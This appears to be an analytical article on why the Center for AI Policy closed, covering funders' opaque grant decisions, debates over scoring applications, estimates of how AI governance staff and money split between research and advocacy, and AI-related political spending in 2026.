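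The messages published in June weaken the adverse selection argument somewhat. It is most convincing if eight donors each looked closely at CAIP and reached the same conclusion. But one SFF recommender was mainly repeating what others had said, one LTFF manager knew little about CAIP, and the appeal mentioned funders who had relied on third parties. A few people in Washington may have influenced several of these decisions, though they may also have been right. Green-Lowe suspected that some of the people whom funders consulted were quite junior, such as first-time congressional fellows, but an outsider could not know who they were or what they had said.

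A later remark, though not about CAIP, supports the commenter's premise that funders hold back what they know. In a forum discussion about hiring at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of its grantmakers wrote that they knew "specific information that makes me bearish" about some groups that SFF had recently funded.

### The argument over scoring

Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish their criteria, assign points to each and tell applicants their scores, so that funding decisions would not depend on guesswork. He had worked this way for five years at HomeBase, which ran grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to two for raising their incomes. Where HomeBase could not measure a result,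 it divided the question into parts and averaged the ratings of independent judges. It then published the scores.

By comparison, Open Philanthropy's message to CAIP contained no numbers. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for AI governance grants, which it weighed "holistically", and Green-Lowe thought the message touched on at most three. He asked how many bills CAIP should have changed for $2 million, or how many meetings it should have held. Other applicants had similar complaints. Apart Research, an AI safety research group, wrote that Open Philanthropy's reviews lacked depth. A senior director at the Brookings Institution told Green-Lowe that his own proposal had been rejected without a detailed explanation.

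One grantmaker defended the vagueness. He argued that if funders counted meetings with Congress, advocates would arrange hundreds of useless ones with unimportant staffers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings. He gave the example of restaurants, which know that inspectors will check for clean floors and can pass most easily by cleaning them. He would also let a funder overrule the total scores if it wrote down why.

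Advocacy is harder to measure than rehousing, though. Housing a family is the result the funder wants, whereas a meeting is only a step towards a law that may never pass. Green-Lowe suggested counting meetings, well-attended events, favourable press mentions, endorsements quoted by congressional offices and changes to bills. CAIP already kept most of these figures and would probably have done well on them. But they would not have settled Open Philanthropy's doubts about CAIP's political skill, because somebody would still have to judge how good the meetings were, and outsiders could not learn which offices had accepted CAIP's changes.

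LTFF already scored applications numerically. The manager in charge of each one rated it from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average passed a threshold, which had usually been between 2.0 and 2.5 but had since risen to 2.9. Green-Lowe called this a step in the right direction, but each score was still one person's overall impression, and applicants could not tell what would raise it. The manager who had worried about CAIP's message told him that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, but Green-Lowe cited several foundations that did. The manager also said that LTFF deliberately chose people with different principles. This is a better defence, though each of them could still have written down their own.

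Another LTFF manager once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01% would prevent 100 of them. He later decided such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe thought even a rough guess would be better than none.

Green-Lowe's most persuasive argument was about warning applicants, not accuracy. He wrote that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might have turned down the job or changed what CAIP did. Open Philanthropy referred to its "continued sense" that CAIP was a poor match for its activities, so it had presumably held that view for some time. Green-Lowe said none of its other messages had been much more detailed. A frank paragraph in 2024, before CAIP grew to ten people, would have helped him more than a score in 2025, and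 Open Philanthropy could have written one without a rubric.

Writing even a frank paragraph takes time, and funders had few people to do it. Green-Lowe estimated that Open Philanthropy could pay a couple of employees to design and explain its criteria for about half a percent of what it spent on AI governance grants. A commenter who had described LTFF's difficulties replied that very few competent people wanted to be full-time grantmakers, and that part-time candidates took almost as long to assess as full-time ones but would do much less work. Green-Lowe suggested hiring staff from ordinary foundations and leaving the technical questions to part-time advisers.

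Coefficient Giving has since described the same shortage. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it advertised for new staff who would each probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. One of its grantmakers expected their own team to spend most of the added time planning strategy and finding founders for new projects.

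## What the closure suggested about funding for AI safety advocacy

CAIP's former staff thought its closure was part of a wider pattern. Green-Lowe spent most of his series arguing that the AI safety movement paid too many people to study how governments should regulate AI and too few to persuade governments to do it. Williams agreed, and both men estimated the size of the imbalance. Their estimates are rough and come from people whose own organisation had run out of money.

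### Researchers and advocates

In mid-2025 Green-Lowe went through the websites and LinkedIn pages of people working on AI governance in the United States. He estimated that there were the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He classified people mainly by job title, counting fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations associates as advocates. He divided managers' time according to what their staff did, and support staff's time according to what their organisation did. He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and anyone whose organisation mainly recruited people, raised funds or ran conferences.

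He also left out CAIP's ten employees, because he expected them to need other jobs soon. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to 1, though it would be slightly higher because some of them were really researchers. He also omitted three British organisations (GovAI, Apollo Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk), which employed 64 researchers between them. Green-Lowe knew of no British team of that size lobbying Washington. Adding those 64 to his original figures gives 4.8 to 1, close to the 5 to 1 that Williams thought more realistic.

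Green-Lowe did not publish his list, because some organisations prefer not to advertise their interest in AI safety, so outsiders cannot easily check how he classified people. The doubtful cases are researchers who also brief officials. To allow for them, he supposed that 200 researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as professionals. That left the equivalent of about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, still almost 3 to 1. On his figures, researchers would have to spend nearly half their time on advocacy before the two groups were equal. He was probably right that researchers were the larger group, even if he misclassified many people.

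### The grantmakers' backgrounds

Green-Lowe thought funders preferred research because most of them had been researchers. To test this, he reviewed the public profiles of people who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, LTFF and SFF. He counted someone as an advocacy expert if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years and had spent some of that time trying to persuade people of a political position. He gave half weight to people with roughly two to four years of advocacy and to other unclear cases. He gave 15% weight to someone with about a year of internships and side projects, because a mid-career advocate would have at least seven times as much experience.

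| Background | People or posts | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear advocacy expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Some incidental political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly academic-style research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

The 1.5 researchers in the third row are three people with substantial research experience, each counted as half. The resulting ratio is 3.8 researchers for every advocate, but it depends heavily on the five close calls, which included posts that Longview had not yet filled. The ratio would be 2.2 to 1 if all five were advocates and 8.6 to 1 if all five were researchers. Green-Lowe also could not include SFF's anonymous recommenders.

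Researchers outnumber advocates on any of these weightings. It is much less clear that this caused funders to neglect advocacy. Green-Lowe reached that conclusion mostly by elimination, having argued in earlier posts that there was no good reason to prefer research. But a funder that has already decided to support research will tend to hire people who understand it, so the preference for research could explain the staffing instead. Most of these funders also occasionally consulted outside political experts. Green-Lowe thought this was a poor substitute for hiring them, because a grantmaker can ignore a consultant without personal consequences but has to keep working with a colleague.

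### Advocacy's share of the money

Williams found that less than 2% of the money in publicly listed grants went to direct advocacy, by which he mainly meant lobbying like CAIP's. He thought the true share was higher because some grants are never made public, and he was 90% confident that it lay between 1% and 15%. Someone who knew the field suggested 2.5% as a best guess. Williams estimated total AI safety spending at about $800 million a year, so a 2.5% share would be around $20 million.

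He was just as unsure about the total, which he thought could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. If both estimates are taken at their extremes, advocacy might have received as little as $4 million a year or as much as $300 million. The $20 million figure is therefore a guess at the rough size of the field, and is too uncertain to support much.

Williams's estimate and Green-Lowe's count, in which advocates were more than a fifth of the staff, could easily both be right. Green-Lowe counted only people working on AI governance in the United States, while Williams's total included technical research and work in other countries. At CAIP's cost of about $160,000 per employee, Green-Lowe's 56 advocates would cost about $9 million a year and his researchers about $32 million. Together, that is only 5% of $800 million, with advocates making up about 1%. The two estimates have different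 implications, since a funder could correct the staff ratio by moving money from policy papers to lobbying without changing the funding for technical research.

### The case for more advocates

Green-Lowe's main argument was that most people in AI governance should work on advocacy. If 1,000 builders are putting up houses on 300 acres, one person can usefully work full-time as a surveyor, because a better layout helps all the others, but if there are only two builders, neither should spend the year surveying. He thought AI governance was like the second case. A law changes AI companies' incentives directly, an advocate tries to get the law passed, and a drafter gives the advocate something to promote. Someone who comments on proposals is a step further away, and someone who writes about general principles is further away still. With fewer than 60 advocates, he argued, the most abstract papers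 could help almost nobody. He wanted perhaps 10% or 20% of the field to work on drafting.

This works only if advocates are the main users of research. AI companies, federal agencies and foreign governments use it too, and a good analysis can remain useful for years. Green-Lowe was more convincing about how little Congress knew. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later he met the director of a congressman's district office, who wanted something that explained what a data centre was. Someone has to meet with these offices to answer such questions, but doing so requires no new research.

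He also listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed but that, as far as he knew, nobody had drafted in enough detail to use. One was GovAI's 2020 suggestion that AI companies promise to share any enormous profits with the rest of humanity, which still needed a clause for a company's charter. Another was LawAI's 2021 suggestion that the government let competitors agree on safety standards without fear of antitrust prosecution, which still needed a waiver letter. Drafting can also expose problems that a paper misses. When CAIP was deciding which department would house its proposed agency, it asked NIST and learned that NIST did not want to enforce anything.

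One commenter replied that a healthy field should propose far more policies than it drafts, because many ideas that look promising turn out to be useless or harmful. Of the eleven ideas, the commenter thought three were clearly good and a fourth was good but not urgent. They were unsure whether easier visas for AI researchers would help or harm, because of the risk of espionage. Green-Lowe agreed that people should propose five or ten times as many ideas as they write up, but he objected to spending that much more time on proposing them, since having an idea should take less time than turning it into a bill.

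Some of Green-Lowe's own examples show that advocates lacked research as well as drafting. CAIP's founders wanted to make AI developers carry insurance, but CAIP never worked out how much. Nobody had good estimates of what it would cost to build monitoring features into AI chips, either. The research needed on both questions was more practical than most of what he was criticising.

### The case against

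Williams found that few funders rejected advocacy altogether, but many held it to a very high standard, partly because AI safety groups compete for the same people's attention. Green-Lowe had estimated that an average congressional staffer could spend only 20 or 30 minutes a year thinking about AI, so the worry seems quite reasonable. If CAIP spent that time on a briefing about music, another group might not get a meeting. Williams replied that a good meeting makes a staffer more interested, and noted that Representative Foster had attended other AI safety events since CAIP's exhibition, though Foster might have attended them anyway.

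Advocacy can also do harm by making AI safety a partisan cause or by leading to a bad law that Congress leaves in place for decades. Williams said he had often worried about this at CAIP, but he pointed out that CAIP had worked to build relationships with offices in both parties and that a bill can include an expiry date. He also thought AI would become a political issue with or without safety advocates, so the effects of their work should be compared with what would happen if they stayed out of the debate.

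Green-Lowe was more confident. CAIP estimated that its bill would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. He compared this with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which would be worth $1 trillion at $1 million per life. The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1% is an assumption, and the people who disagreed with him mostly doubted that a particular law would reduce the risk at all. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had written in 2023 that he only tentatively thought some policies would improve the odds. A funder that unsure could reasonably pay for more research, though Green-Lowe was right that research could never remove all doubt before AI companies moved ahead.

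Others thought the movement lacked suitable people. Williams noted that most AI safety advocates had at least ten years' experience, and that more than ten programmes trained researchers but none led directly into advocacy. Such a shortage would make it hard to spend a large sum well and quickly, but it would not explain turning away qualified people. One experienced British lobbyist reported finding only one or two suitable openings in the previous six to twelve months.

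A dispute in 2026 illustrated the risks. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte had published a draft of nearly 300 pages that would have turned the strictest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and overridden many other state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Open Philanthropy had once supported, ran advertisements against Trahan for proposing to override state laws. In *The Flood*, Leicht argued that the campaign ignored the draft's real benefits for safety and might discourage other politicians from proposing compromises. Leicht liked the draft but admitted that it would probably have failed anyway, and the group may have been right to hold out for a better law. An outside donor who wanted more "AI safety advocacy" could have been paying for support for the bill or for the campaign against it.

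Neither side has the evidence it needs. Green-Lowe and Williams would have to show that adding an advocate influences what Congress does more than adding a researcher, perhaps by comparing bills or offices that received attention with similar ones that did not. Williams looked at studies of ordinary citizens lobbying their representatives and found them weak. The sceptics would have to identify a harmful clause that advocates promoted, or an office that refused to see one safety group because another had already visited. Williams reported that nobody he spoke to about the closure argued that CAIP did more harm than good.

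### Funders after CAIP

The main funders sought specialist staff while CAIP was closing. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert in June. Green-Lowe welcomed both steps but thought one or two specialists could not judge a whole field's applications.

It is hard to tell from public records how much this changed their grants. In 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum searched the 158 grants that Coefficient Giving had listed for its AI fund in 2025 and found only three for policy work. A commenter replied that there were others, including grants of over $1 million to GovAI, the Center for a New American Security and Global Shield. The contributor accepted that searching for the word "policy" had been a poor method, but believed that the additional recipients were all ordinary charities, which can do little lobbying.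 The only notable grant to a lobbying group that the contributor had found was $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. The additional grants show that Coefficient Giving supports a good deal of policy work, but not that it became more willing to fund groups like CAIP.

Tax status may have been only part of the problem. Another commenter wrote that charities that campaign publicly about the danger of extinction, such as PauseAI US and Palisade, were also short of money, even though foundations can give to them freely. If so, large funders were avoiding groups because of their message as well as their tax status.

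LTFF, which had rejected CAIP in 2024, announced in 2026 that it was closing. One of its managers said that grants close to policy and advocacy were among those that had created legal and reputational difficulties for its host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that this had gradually affected what he was willing to consider. This suggests that advocacy faced an extra obstacle at LTFF, though it is not evidence about CAIP's own application. Up to three-quarters of LTFF's remaining money will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding round that accepts applications from 501(c)(4) groups. The first round was expected to give away $15 million to $25 million, with Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the donors, so a group like CAIP could apply for both men's money in one place.

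### Money from AI companies and their staff

The AI industry provided by far the largest new sums, and much of that money went into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates), began in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wanted light regulation of AI and a single national law. Its main donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

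A rival network, Public First, supported stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million in ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. It barred the group from using either gift to influence elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million.

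Employees of AI companies and safety organisations were also donating. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors, including an OpenAI researcher, had spent $48 million on the 2026 races by mid-October. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million. Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

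By the election, safety groups and populist critics of AI had outspent the industry's side through AI-focused super PACs, $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Public First spent about $15 million, more than nine times CAIP's minimum annual budget, supporting a single candidate, Alex Bores, in a New York primary that he lost.

The comparison shows how quickly the shortage of political money ended, though election spending is different from lobbying. It is also unclear what the money achieved. Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs candidates who support regulation, won all six races it entered, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, thought AI's effect on the congressional results was uncertain. Democrats won heavily across the country, and most of the candidates they replaced would probably have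 lost even without advertisements about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided most votes, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

Lobbying groups now have more to do, and there may not be enough of them. Leicht expected many AI company employees to become rich when their employers went public, and thought they would find only a handful of advocacy groups able to use their money. Because giving it all to those few would make them easy targets, he wanted funders to support a wider range of new groups. He wanted them to start early, since a new group needs time to build a reputation in Washington. If CAIP had stayed open, it would have had three years to do that by 2026.

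### Who does CAIP's work now

Several organisations lobby openly about catastrophic risk:

- ControlAI campaigns against human extinction from AI and says it has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. It accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more.
- The AI Policy Network has lobbied Congress since early 2024 about the dangers of superintelligence, mostly as a matter of national security.
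- PauseAI US wants a treaty banning superintelligence until people know how to control it. By 2025 its volunteers and staff had held over 100 meetings with state and federal policymakers.
- The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund works mainly on chip exports and the misuse of AI. It spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025.

These groups cover much of what CAIP did in its meetings, and some are blunter about extinction. None seems to have taken over CAIP's other main job, to write and keep revising a complete licensing bill. Williams knew of no advocacy group doing that when CAIP closed. PauseAI US asks for something stricter than licensing, while the AI Policy Network concentrates on proposals it thinks Congress might accept.

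Some of CAIP's ideas now have much more powerful supporters. Anthropic wants independent evaluation of dangerous models and says governments should ultimately be able to slow or block their deployment. This is close to what CAIP asked for in 2025, although Anthropic's July statement did not call for a permit before every release. Anthropic can also pay for its own lobbying. But it would have to obey any law it helped write, so Congress still has a use for a group that knows the subject and does not sell AI.
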